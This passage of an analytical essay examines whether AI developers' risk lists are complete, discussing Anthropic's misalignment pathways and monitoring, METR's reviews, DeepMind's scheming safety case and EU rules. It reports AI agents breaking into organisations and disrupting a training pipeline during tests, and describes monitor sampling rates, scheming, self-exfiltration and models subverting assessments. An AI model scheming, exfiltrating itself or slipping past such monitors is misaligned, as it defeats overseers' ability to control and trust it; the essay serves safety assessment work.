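Each division separates what has a property from what lacks it, so the uncovered part contains every pathway the analysts missed, as the branch for novel attacks does in Goemans and colleagues' cyber template.

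Anthropic breaks covered harm down further. It distinguishes misalignment that it has reason to believe exists from unknown misalignment, and divides the unknown kind into forms that would appear across many inputs and forms that need a particular context. For each of these three types, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment occurs, the harm to expect if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. With invented figures, a type with a 1% chance of occurring that would kill 10,000 people, and against which safeguards fail 5% of the time, contributes

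0.01 × 10,000 × 0.05 = 5

expected deaths. thezvi calls these steps accounting identities. They are true by definition, but they help only someone who can measure the terms. For uncovered harm the difficulty is greater still, because nobody can test a safeguard against a pathway that nobody has described.

Some of the definitions also depend on the list. Anthropic calls misalignment "severe" if it could contribute to one of the eight priority pathways. An analyst looking for severe misalignment could therefore miss a model with a tendency that matters only on a pathway that isn't on the list. In thezvi's view, these definitions encourage readers to treat the listed threats as the only ones that matter.

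### Claim 7

Anthropic supports its conclusion with eight claims. Claims 1 to 6 concern covered harm, and Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is the completeness claim. Anthropic argues that it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could identify. For each pathway, it argues that the harm is unlikely or that the company would detect and stop it.

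Claim 7 also supports part of the argument about covered harm. Part of Claim 5 is that safeguards would probably prevent irreversible catastrophes from internal use. Anthropic focuses there on self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment, and according to thezvi it refers back to Claim 7 for the reasoning. An error in the threat modelling would therefore affect the estimate for listed pathways as well as unlisted ones.

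Claim 7 relies on expert judgement to produce the list of risk sources, and on tests and monitoring to assess its entries. None of these measures how much the experts missed. Anthropic could estimate that by running a pruning test or by comparing the list with one made by a second team.

The obvious criticism of Claim 7 is that it is only a claim to have searched carefully. thezvi finds the threat modelling "useful, and necessary, but not sufficient", and says that ruling out eight pathways does not rule out everything else. In many of the arguments, he writes, a danger is judged unlikely because its clearest or strongest form has been shown to be unlikely. That conclusion doesn't follow if a less dramatic form is more common. His example is the misbehaviour of OpenAI's agents before and during the Hugging Face attack, in which he thinks most of the harm was incidental. The agents disrupted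 a training pipeline without intending to sabotage safety research, but the disruption could still have distorted that research.

His other objection draws on how developers test machine learning models. They use examples left out of the training data, because a good score on the training examples may only show that the model has learned those examples. Anthropic's staff knew the eight pathways when they designed the company's defences. The defences' success against all eight is therefore weak evidence that they would work against a ninth, unless the staff did not plan for those eight in particular.

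Even eight properly hidden pathways would not settle the matter. Suppose the defences stopped all eight, and the eight were a random sample of every possible pathway. The highest failure rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 31%.

Nearly a third of the unlisted pathways could defeat the defences, and the assumption of a random sample is generous.

### The best reply to the criticism

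Anthropic's strongest defence is Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If a model cannot plan or act in secret, the company should notice a dangerous plan whichever pathway it follows. The list then has to cover only harms that need no concealment or happen too fast to respond to. thezvi agrees that a broad version of Claim 1 would help in many areas, and thinks it is probably true for now. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail without Claim 1.

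The defence depends on how well the company's monitoring works on behaviour that nobody has listed. According to thezvi, one of Anthropic's automated monitors checks a 25% sample of potentially consequential actions by the most common coding agents. Suppose a model makes ten separate attempts at something harmful, and the monitor recognises a listed behaviour 80% of the time when it sees one. The chance of catching at least one attempt is

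1 − (1 − 0.25 × 0.8)¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

If the monitor recognises an unlisted behaviour only 4% of the time, the chance falls to about 10%. The recognition rates are invented, but they illustrate why the argument that repeated attempts would expose a model is much weaker for unlisted pathways.

Besides the eight pathways, Anthropic's monitors flag deception of users, attempts to avoid observation and actions that weaken security. thezvi would also have them flag anything they cannot explain, since a strange but apparently harmless event might be the first sign of a pathway that nobody has considered. He also objects that the monitoring skips steps in which the model uses no tools, although a model could plan or persuade during those steps.

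The company's recent record gives some reason for doubt, because it overlooked its models' break-ins at three organisations until it searched its old test runs. Its logs contained the evidence, but Claim 1 requires the company to notice such behaviour without being prompted by another company's disclosure.

Claim 1 also does not rule out harm from a model that is hiding nothing. The misalignment section excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, so none of the three parts of the total includes the coding agent's made-up package names. thezvi relays a related point from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that a model might carelessly start other agents or train a new model, and these could be misaligned even if the first model was not.

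Confidence in arguments from inability should also fall as models improve. In the pilot, Anthropic expected that near-future models might be able to deliberately subvert many of its alignment assessments. The company was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to the August report quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

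A more modest reply is that any argument about unknown pathways has to end in a judgement that the search was good enough, and that Anthropic has at least published its judgement so others can challenge it. This is a good reason to publish Claim 7, but it does not reduce the uncovered harm.

### The rating of the total

Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk from misalignment in August, from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company attributed the change to recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

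The split makes the last remark hard to defend. Total risk cannot be smaller than any of its parts, and Claim 8 rates the engineered part "low". As thezvi points out, the overall rating therefore cannot be better than "low", even if the covered risk is very low and the uncovered risk is zero. He also knows of no strict definition of either term, and without one a reader cannot work out how much uncovered harm the rating allows.

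Incidents in cyber tests changed the rating, even though cyberattacks are not among the report's three threat models. Anthropic could reasonably say that it learned about its models' tendencies and its own monitoring from the incidents, but that they did not add a new pathway to catastrophe.

### What METR's reviews covered

Anthropic asked its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and METR to review the pilot. Both could read the passages that the company removed from the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also considers whether the assessment applies to future models within a stated scope. This matters for the list because Opus 4's successor might be able to follow a pathway that Opus 4 was too unreliable to follow.

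In February 2026, Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of it. METR had the full text and assessed the scope of the company's five redactions, the stated reasons for them, whether they fairly balanced secrecy and openness, and whether any of them affected METR's main disagreements with the report.

A check on redactions can catch important material that Anthropic wrote and then withheld, but not a pathway that nobody at the company wrote down. To find a missing pathway, a reviewer has to build a separate list and compare it with Anthropic's.

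The February Risk Report also concludes that the catastrophic risk from automated research and development is very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that the report does not adequately support this conclusion. The finding doesn't count against the eight pathways, because it concerns a different threat model from sabotage, but it shows that a reviewer invited by the developer can still reach an unfavourable verdict.

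The August report had less outside scrutiny. Anthropic says that since 29 April 2026 its policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. thezvi notes that the trust did not request a review of the August report. The report does include a review by Claude, which, like thezvi, raised the concern that Anthropic may train its models towards whatever it plans to measure. A METR staff member also attacked the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. But neither Claude's review nor a test of one safeguard can replace an independent search for missing pathways.

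### Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

A developer can avoid listing pathways if it finds something that every pathway requires. Google DeepMind tried this in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which concerns scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that its developer did not intend. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most capable humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances.
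2. Tests on substitute tasks indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth or has too little situational awareness.

If both steps hold, the model cannot cause severe harm by any pathway, including those nobody has imagined. Step 1 now contains the completeness claim, that every pathway to severe harm requires both abilities. A single credible exception would defeat that claim, whatever the model's test results.

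*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six people from SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London. Each worked on it about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's time in total. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little involvement.

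The team used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases. It aims for confidence that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Each member first read the safety case alone and noted concerns. Together, they examined its scope and logic, drew a model of the system, and brainstormed ways the system could cause severe harm. They worked out four of these in detail. Two members went through the whole argument looking for defeaters, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. Finally, the team developed its three most promising counter-arguments.

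### What the reviewers found missing

The most serious problem was in step 1. Google DeepMind supported this step with the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and labelled the evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph arguing that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, with no formal threat modelling or worked examples. They also concluded that the sources cited for situational awareness support only the weaker claim that it comes in degrees and matters for safety.

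They then looked for counterexamples and proposed two. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, somebody had access to a sensitive system and the ordinary controls failed, with no need for stealth.

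The CrowdStrike case is the stronger of the two. Because Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, the reviewers set their own threshold at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the financial threshold, so it does not count as severe harm by their standard. Both events were also accidents, while the safety case is about deliberate action by a misaligned model. They refute the premise about human employees and weaken step 1, but they do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause such harm on purpose.

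The reviewers' own pathways go beyond deliberate action. In some, a current model weakens the company's defences and a later model exploits the weakness. The weakening can come from sabotage, or from staff relying too heavily on AI and letting their own checks lapse. The reviewers add that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm. None of this requires a misaligned model, so the same pathways would be missing from Anthropic's eight.

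Much of the other missing material concerns scope. The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case covers mistakes, or people who misuse a model that is also scheming. They also could not tell whether "AI model" means the language model alone or includes its tools, memory and safeguards. The case applies to "internal deployment", which could mean one research team or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. A model with access to Android's code could reach far more people than one that helps with experiments.

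It is also unclear when the case would stop being valid. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind deception make an AI product more useful, so the developer is working to increase abilities the model must lack for the case to hold. The reviewers say the argument should include a description of the behaviour that would make it invalid.

The reviewers had no access to a hazard analysis or any other engineering record behind the case, and could not establish whether Google DeepMind had relied on the case for a deployment decision or published it only as research. If it was research, the missing records are much less of a failing. The reviewers also praise the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and some of its possible defeaters, and the company for releasing its tests.

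### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer whose warning Touzet and colleagues cite, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and the finished argument leaves out the scenarios they never examined. Defenders of safety cases reply that developers can list defeaters and independent reviewers can look for what the developers missed.

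Google DeepMind's case gives Leveson's critique some support. It includes careful tests for step 2 but little more than an analogy for step 1, where a search for exceptions would have been most useful. An outside team found one exception, the CrowdStrike outage, a well-known event from the previous year. The weakness in step 1 fits the pattern Leveson predicts, but it does not prove confirmation bias because it could have other causes, such as a lack of time.

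The same case supports part of the reply. The reviewers could challenge step 1 because Google DeepMind had written it down. If the company had published only test results and a statement that the model was safe, the reviewers would have had to guess why the company thought stealth mattered.

Listing defeaters has done less to correct the problem. A defeater corrects an argument only if somebody answers it or lowers their confidence to match. The reviewers found unresolved defeaters in Google DeepMind's argument. Anthropic says in its August report that it might be wrong about covert capabilities, and that dangerous tendencies could emerge suddenly as models grow. thezvi complains that the company concedes versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. This is slightly unfair, since Anthropic did raise its overall rating because of uncertainty.

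Independent review has a better record in these examples, but reviewers have biases too. A team that sets out to find faults may accept a weak counterexample, as the Knight Capital case suggests. Reviewers may also adopt the developer's view of the problem. The team that examined Google DeepMind's case read it before brainstorming pathways, so its members already had stealth and situational awareness in mind.

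## What a risk modelling report has to show

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had no hazard analysis, so they could not tell how thoroughly anyone had looked for exceptions to the case's main premise. A risk modelling report is meant to supply that information by recording the list of risk sources, how the analysts made it and why they think it is complete. A good report gives someone outside the project enough detail to find an omission.

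### The scope and the entries

Readers need a scope precise enough to settle hard cases. For the coding agent, "damage above $1 billion in a year" leaves unclear whether the limit applies to one event or to the year's total, and whether it includes losses to people who never bought the agent. Those people's losses matter a lot for the made-up package names, because a malicious package does most of its damage after it spreads through a widely used product. If the coding company counted only its own customers' losses, its estimate would fall without the agent becoming any safer.

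The report also needs a rule for how finely it divides risk sources, since broad entries can make a short list look complete. It can, for example, split an entry whenever two parts of it need different safeguards. Under this rule, "the agent installs harmful software" becomes at least two entries, because a check for made-up package names would not stop an attacker who takes over a genuine package. If two teams follow the same rule, a reader can also compare their lists, which a capture-recapture estimate requires.

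Each time the analysts divide a category, they should write down why the parts cover the whole. Evidence alone does not provide that reason. Feakins and colleagues criticise the cyber inability template for attaching evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, without an argument linking the two. The coding company would make the same mistake if it wrote "unlisted risks are acceptable" and cited its monitoring plan. A reader would still need to know how much damage could occur before monitoring led to a shutdown.

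### The record of the search

For each method, the report should give the date, the participants' fields and employers, the system description they used, and the number of new sources they found. An entry might read "STPA workshop, 12 March, six machine learning engineers, diagram version 3, 14 new sources". From this, a reader can see that no participant specialised in attacks on software suppliers, and can check whether diagram version 3 includes the public package registry. The report should also list the methods in the order the company used them, because if the last one still found five serious sources, the company probably stopped too early.

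The report should list the risk sources that the analysts considered and left out, because a reader cannot otherwise tell a deliberate exclusion from an oversight. The evidence needed depends on the reason for leaving a source out. If the design makes a harm impossible, the company needs to test the barrier that prevents it. If the risk is small, the company needs to put an upper limit on it and count that amount towards the total risk. If the source is outside the scope, the company needs to name whoever is responsible for it, since two companies can each assume that the other is handling it.

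If anyone has estimated what the search missed, the report should give the estimate both as a number of risk sources and as an amount of risk, and explain the method and assumptions behind it. If nobody has, the report should say so plainly.

### Plans for the risk nobody listed

A company can deal with risk from unlisted sources through a safety margin, a staged release and monitoring. A margin reserves part of the tolerable risk for sources missing from the list. A staged release limits how many people an unlisted source can harm at first, and monitoring shortens the time during which it can cause harm.

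The report should show how these measures work together. Suppose an unnoticed fault would cost each customer $100,000 a day, and the company needs 13 days to detect it, decide what to do and shut the agent down. The total loss would be $260 million with 200 customers, but $1.3 billion with 1,000, which is over the threshold. The company therefore has a reason to stay at 200 customers until it can respond faster. The calculation does not cover a fault that does all its damage within an hour, or damage that spreads beyond the customers, so the report has to treat those cases separately.

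The report should list each known defeater next to the claims it threatens, and either answer it or state how much it lowers the company's confidence. The events that force a revision should be observable. "The agent gains a new way to download code" is a better trigger than "a significant change in risk", because people can argue about whether a change is significant. The report also has to name the person who must act on each trigger and set a deadline.

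### A specimen page

This invented page describes the coding agent after the company discovered the problem with package names and added a safeguard. "Accepted" means the source is on the list and the company considers its remaining risk acceptable.

| | Accepted source | Excluded source |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | The agent makes up names of software packages | The agent edits software that controls industrial machinery |
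| Path to harm | An attacker registers a name, the agent installs the package, and it spreads through a widely used product | A faulty edit gets past a plant's own tests and destroys equipment |
| Reason for the decision | The agent can now install only packages on an approved list | Contracts forbid this use |
| Calculation | 30 in 100,000 before the safeguard, times a 0.02 chance that a malicious package gets onto the approved list | A 0.001 chance that a customer breaks the contract at a plant where this much damage is possible, times a 0.001 chance that an edit causes it |
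| Yearly risk of damage above $1 billion | 0.6 in 100,000 | At most 0.1 in 100,000 |
| Known defeater | The person who approves packages may rely on the agent's advice | The company cannot see what every customer's code controls |
| Revise if | The agent gains another way to download code | A customer connects the agent to such machinery |

The other three listed sources still contribute 3, 1 and 2 in 100,000, so the listed risk is 6.6 in 100,000. The excluded source adds 0.1, because a contract can discourage a use without preventing it. The limit is 10 in 100,000, which leaves 3.3 for sources the company has not identified.

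The page ends with a completeness statement. The company could word it at three strengths:

| Strength | Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | "We completed the search described in this report, and found no further source that we consider important." | Full records of the search, including the exclusions |
| Medium | "No unlisted source has a yearly risk above 1 in 100,000." | A separate team's list, a pruning test, a review of incidents, and a reason why these would have revealed a source of that size |
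| Strong | "All unlisted sources together have a yearly risk of at most 3.3 in 100,000." | A limit on the total harm that holds whatever its source |

The weak statement describes what the company did. A reader can check it against the records but still has to judge whether the search was good enough, as with Anthropic's Claim 7. The medium statement is more informative because one counterexample would refute it, but several sources just below its cut-off could still put the total risk over the limit.

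Only the strong statement completes the safety case, and a longer search would probably not be enough to support it. The company could instead restrict the release to 200 customers who can each lose at most $4 million and who do not pass the agent's code on to anyone else. Their combined losses could not exceed $800 million, whatever the cause. The company would then have to show that these restrictions hold and that no damage reaches outsiders. The restrictions would also lower the listed risks, so the company would need to recalculate all the figures on the page.

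A company that has evidence for only the weak statement should use it throughout the report, including in the summary, where a careful sentence about the search can easily turn into "we have identified all major risks".

### What the EU Code requires

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Providers can use the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive evidence that they comply.

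The Code's safety chapter applies to models, not to the systems that others build with them, so it would not cover a coding company that only builds on someone else's model. But the model's provider is supposed to consider the software that customers can reasonably be expected to connect to the model. The European Commission adds in its guidance on agents that the provider's risk management duties include considering a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. A provider that took these duties seriously might examine package installation, but the Code does not specify how far along the chain of connected software it has to look.

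Under Measure 2.1, providers start by "compiling a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic". They draw on the types of risk in an appendix and consider general research, information about their own and similar models, serious incidents, near misses, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic. Another appendix lists risks that every provider has to include.

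Under Measure 2.2, the provider develops "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each identified risk. Their number and level of detail must also be "appropriate", so one provider could write three scenarios for cyberattacks and another three hundred. Neither measure sets a rule for when to stop searching or requires an estimate of what the search missed.

The next stage, risk analysis, includes modelling and estimating "each identified systemic risk". Providers then have to determine whether "the systemic risks stemming from the model" are acceptable. The second phrase is wider, because a risk can stem from a model without anyone having identified it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says providers repeat the process until the risk is acceptable "across all identified risks". Most providers will probably apply it that way, since they cannot model a risk they don't know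 about. But to conclude that the risks from the model as a whole are acceptable, they also need to claim that their list of identified risks is complete, and these measures do not tell them to do so.

The Code is more specific about revision. Providers must run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by elapsed time, computing power, user access or the tools available to the model. They must also reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it is no longer adequate. One example is a serious incident or near miss involving "their models or similar models", so an accident at one company can oblige another to reassess its framework. However, the example covers only incidents that probably indicate an unacceptable risk. A harmless incident with a cause missing from the list might not qualify, though it would be good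 evidence that the list is incomplete.

The AI Office receives each provider's unredacted framework within five business days of the provider confirming it. But according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies have to give the public summaries of their frameworks and model reports, with "high-level descriptions" of their risk assessment results. Such a summary probably wouldn't explain why a company excluded a particular risk source.

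### What the ISO register records

ISO's general vocabulary defines a risk register as a record of information about identified risks, so a register can meet the definition and contain nothing about the risks that analysts missed. The definition of risk identification that Ziosi and colleagues quote, the "process of finding, recognising and describing risks", has the same limit because it doesn't specify how much searching is enough. They want a register to include its scope, assumptions, methods and version history, which would let a reader judge the search, but a company could keep a register without estimating what it had missed.

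Ziosi and colleagues report that risk management standards require organisations to consider how well safeguards work in practice and how they might fail. On the specimen page, the company therefore has to justify the 0.02 chance of a malicious package getting onto the approved list. This may be difficult, because many safeguards for frontier AI are too new to have a track record.

### Who should set the scope

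Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases focus on too narrow a set of hazards. Many consider only catastrophes, which an influential framework by Joshua Clymer and others defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. But a misaligned model could also do lesser harm, for example by flattering users in ways that amplify bias or damage their mental health.

Feakins and colleagues' main example is goal misspecification, in which a system pursues a badly specified objective. Safety researchers already recognise this as a hazard. Feakins and colleagues ask whether it becomes a hazardous event only once it causes billions of dollars in damage, or only if the system is superintelligent and scheming. They also ask who decides.

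Analysts should list risk sources, such as a badly specified goal, before they apply the damage threshold, and use the threshold only to decide what the company has to do about each source. A narrower scope would let a small team examine a few severe harms in depth, and the company could deal with flattery in a separate assessment. But analysts often cannot tell how much damage a source could do until they have worked through its scenarios. Twenty losses of $50 million from the same flaw also add up to $1 billion.

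Feakins and colleagues also object that most AI safety cases assess whether a finished model is safe to deploy and give little attention to how the developer made it. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not simply because test planes do not crash. The 2026 break-ins by agents in training and evaluation support a scope that begins well before release.

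Feakins and colleagues say that regulators, users and developers all need to decide how much residual risk to tolerate, but they do not settle who should choose the hazards. Developers know their systems best, but they can make a safety case easier by leaving out an expensive problem. Regulators can require a minimum set of harms but are unlikely to know every tool an agent can reach. People outside both groups may bear the losses. Ziosi and colleagues describe IEEE 7010, a standard that requires organisations to identify people affected indirectly. For self-driving cars, its examples include pedestrians, taxi unions and disability advocates. For the coding agent, the equivalent would include people who maintain public registries and companies that use the customers' software.

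A sensible division of responsibility would be for regulators to consult the people affected, then decide which harms count and how much risk is tolerable. The developer would propose the boundary of the system, and the people who run the connected services would check it. Consultation could easily become a formality, though. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for involving affected people systematically are still limited or little used.

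### Building the case for discovery

A wider scope makes the list longer, and some researchers doubt it can be completed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* and concluded that listing every hazard of an AI system before it operates is "infeasible", because some capabilities and risks appear only in realistic testing. They argue that a safety case's credibility should depend on its ability to adapt, "not on being once exhaustive".

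Their "discovery-driven" pattern starts from a limited claim, that a system is safe for certain tasks, in a certain context, under certain controls. Three arguments support it:

- The controls on access, isolation and rate of use work as intended.
- The developer has explained the cause of each risk it has discovered and put a safeguard in place against it.
- Tests after the safeguard show that the remaining rate of failure is below a set threshold, within a statistical margin.

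The developer also documents how it keeps looking for new risks and connects the results to monitoring triggers. A companion pattern for updates requires a controlled procedure for making and reversing changes, a comparison with the previous version, and safety measurements that stay within limits set in advance.

For the coding agent, the discovered risk would be the made-up package names and the safeguard would be the approved list. If testers prompted the agent to install an unapproved package 3,000 times and it never succeeded, the company could claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 0.1%. This is useful evidence about the safeguard, but not about the next risk the company will discover.

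The pattern therefore works only if the company finds each new risk before it causes unacceptable harm, or keeps the first occurrence small. A staged release can achieve this for faults whose damage builds up slowly. For a sudden catastrophe, the company would need either to have listed the source in advance or to have a control that works without knowing the source. Lee and colleagues partly provide for this by putting controls first, but the company must then show that the controls cover every route to severe harm. They also ask for "completeness of evaluation coverage", so the company has to justify the completeness of its tests as well.

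Their case study concerns an AI system that replaces one of two human reviewers of government tenders. It uses a pattern that compares a new system with an existing one, so it does not test the discovery pattern. On 200 synthetic tenders, reviewers disagreed in 2.8% of cases when one was an AI system and 3.0% when both were human. The comparison is reasonable for consistency, but it would not reveal a new kind of harm that affected both pairs or that the measurements did not include.

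Lee and colleagues agree with Feakins and colleagues that a safety case should last for the system's whole life. They differ mainly over how much the developer has to know at the start. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* also recommends dealing with unknown risks through continuing risk management. A risk modelling report can use both approaches if it keeps them separate. The list would show what the company knew on the day of release. A dated log of discoveries would show how often the list had been wrong, how each omission was found and how much damage it did before then. A fast repair process offers little reassurance if customers keep finding serious risk sources before the company does.

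### Testing the people who rely on the report

A report that looks complete is also less reassuring if the person who approves the release does not understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good safety case is weaker evidence than it used to be that its writers understood the system, because developers work under time pressure and AI systems can now produce coherent documents that no human has fully understood. For example, a language model could write a convincing list of risk sources in minutes.

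Their August 2026 proposal adds two documents. The first, the Understanding Basis, explains why the available understanding is sufficient for a particular decision. It covers whether the argument is consistent, how evidence supports it, whether its simplifications are "true enough", and where it disagrees with outside knowledge. The specimen page uses one such simplification when it adds up the risks as if they were separate, so the company would have to explain why this does not distort the decision.

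The proposal also includes prompts for finding suppressed doubts, such as prompts to check whether a case becomes coherent "only by narrowing the system boundary" and whether its writers have smoothed away experts' dissenting views. These checks could reveal that a company left the package registry out of its diagram because including it made the argument harder to make.

In the second document, the Personal Understanding Statement, decision-makers set out what they understand about the safety argument, the system, the decision and the reasons for framing it that way. They should be able to explain each of these, trace the reasoning, predict the effect of a change, raise challenges and say how the case might need revising. They can defer to specialists but have to justify doing so. Suggested tests include defending the case without automated help and finding the flaw in a plausible AI-written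 argument. Another test uses HAZOP's guidewords. For example, a tester could apply "less" to the claim that someone checks every addition to the approved list, and ask what would happen if that person checked only half.

Decision-makers also keep a register of what they do not understand. For each gap, they record how much they do understand and whether the decision depends on it. The head of the coding company might not know how the malware tests work, and might need only their results. But suppose she does not know where the 0.02 chance for the approved list comes from. If the true figure were 0.15, the packages would contribute 4.5 in 100,000 and the known total would be 10.6 in 100,000, over the limit. Because the decision depends on that figure, she would have to learn more, justify deferring to someone who knows, or decline to approve the release.

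Barrett, who led the outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case, tried the method with colleagues on a fictional robotics company that wants a coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. They report that questions about understanding led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. For example, when they examined the claim that the company could take the agent down in time, they considered the delay between detection and response, growth in the agent's capabilities, and code already in shipped products. Shipped code is a serious problem for any coding agent, because switching off the agent does not remove what it has written.

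They also found that customers would benefit from safety cases for the AI models they build on, which developers do not currently provide. These customers have to write their own lists of risk sources without seeing the model developer's.

The trial shows that people familiar with the method can use it productively. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of decision-makers' understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish real understanding from a rehearsed answer. The register also depends on people recognising what they don't understand, and a decision-maker who had never heard of public package registries would not record them as something she didn't understand.
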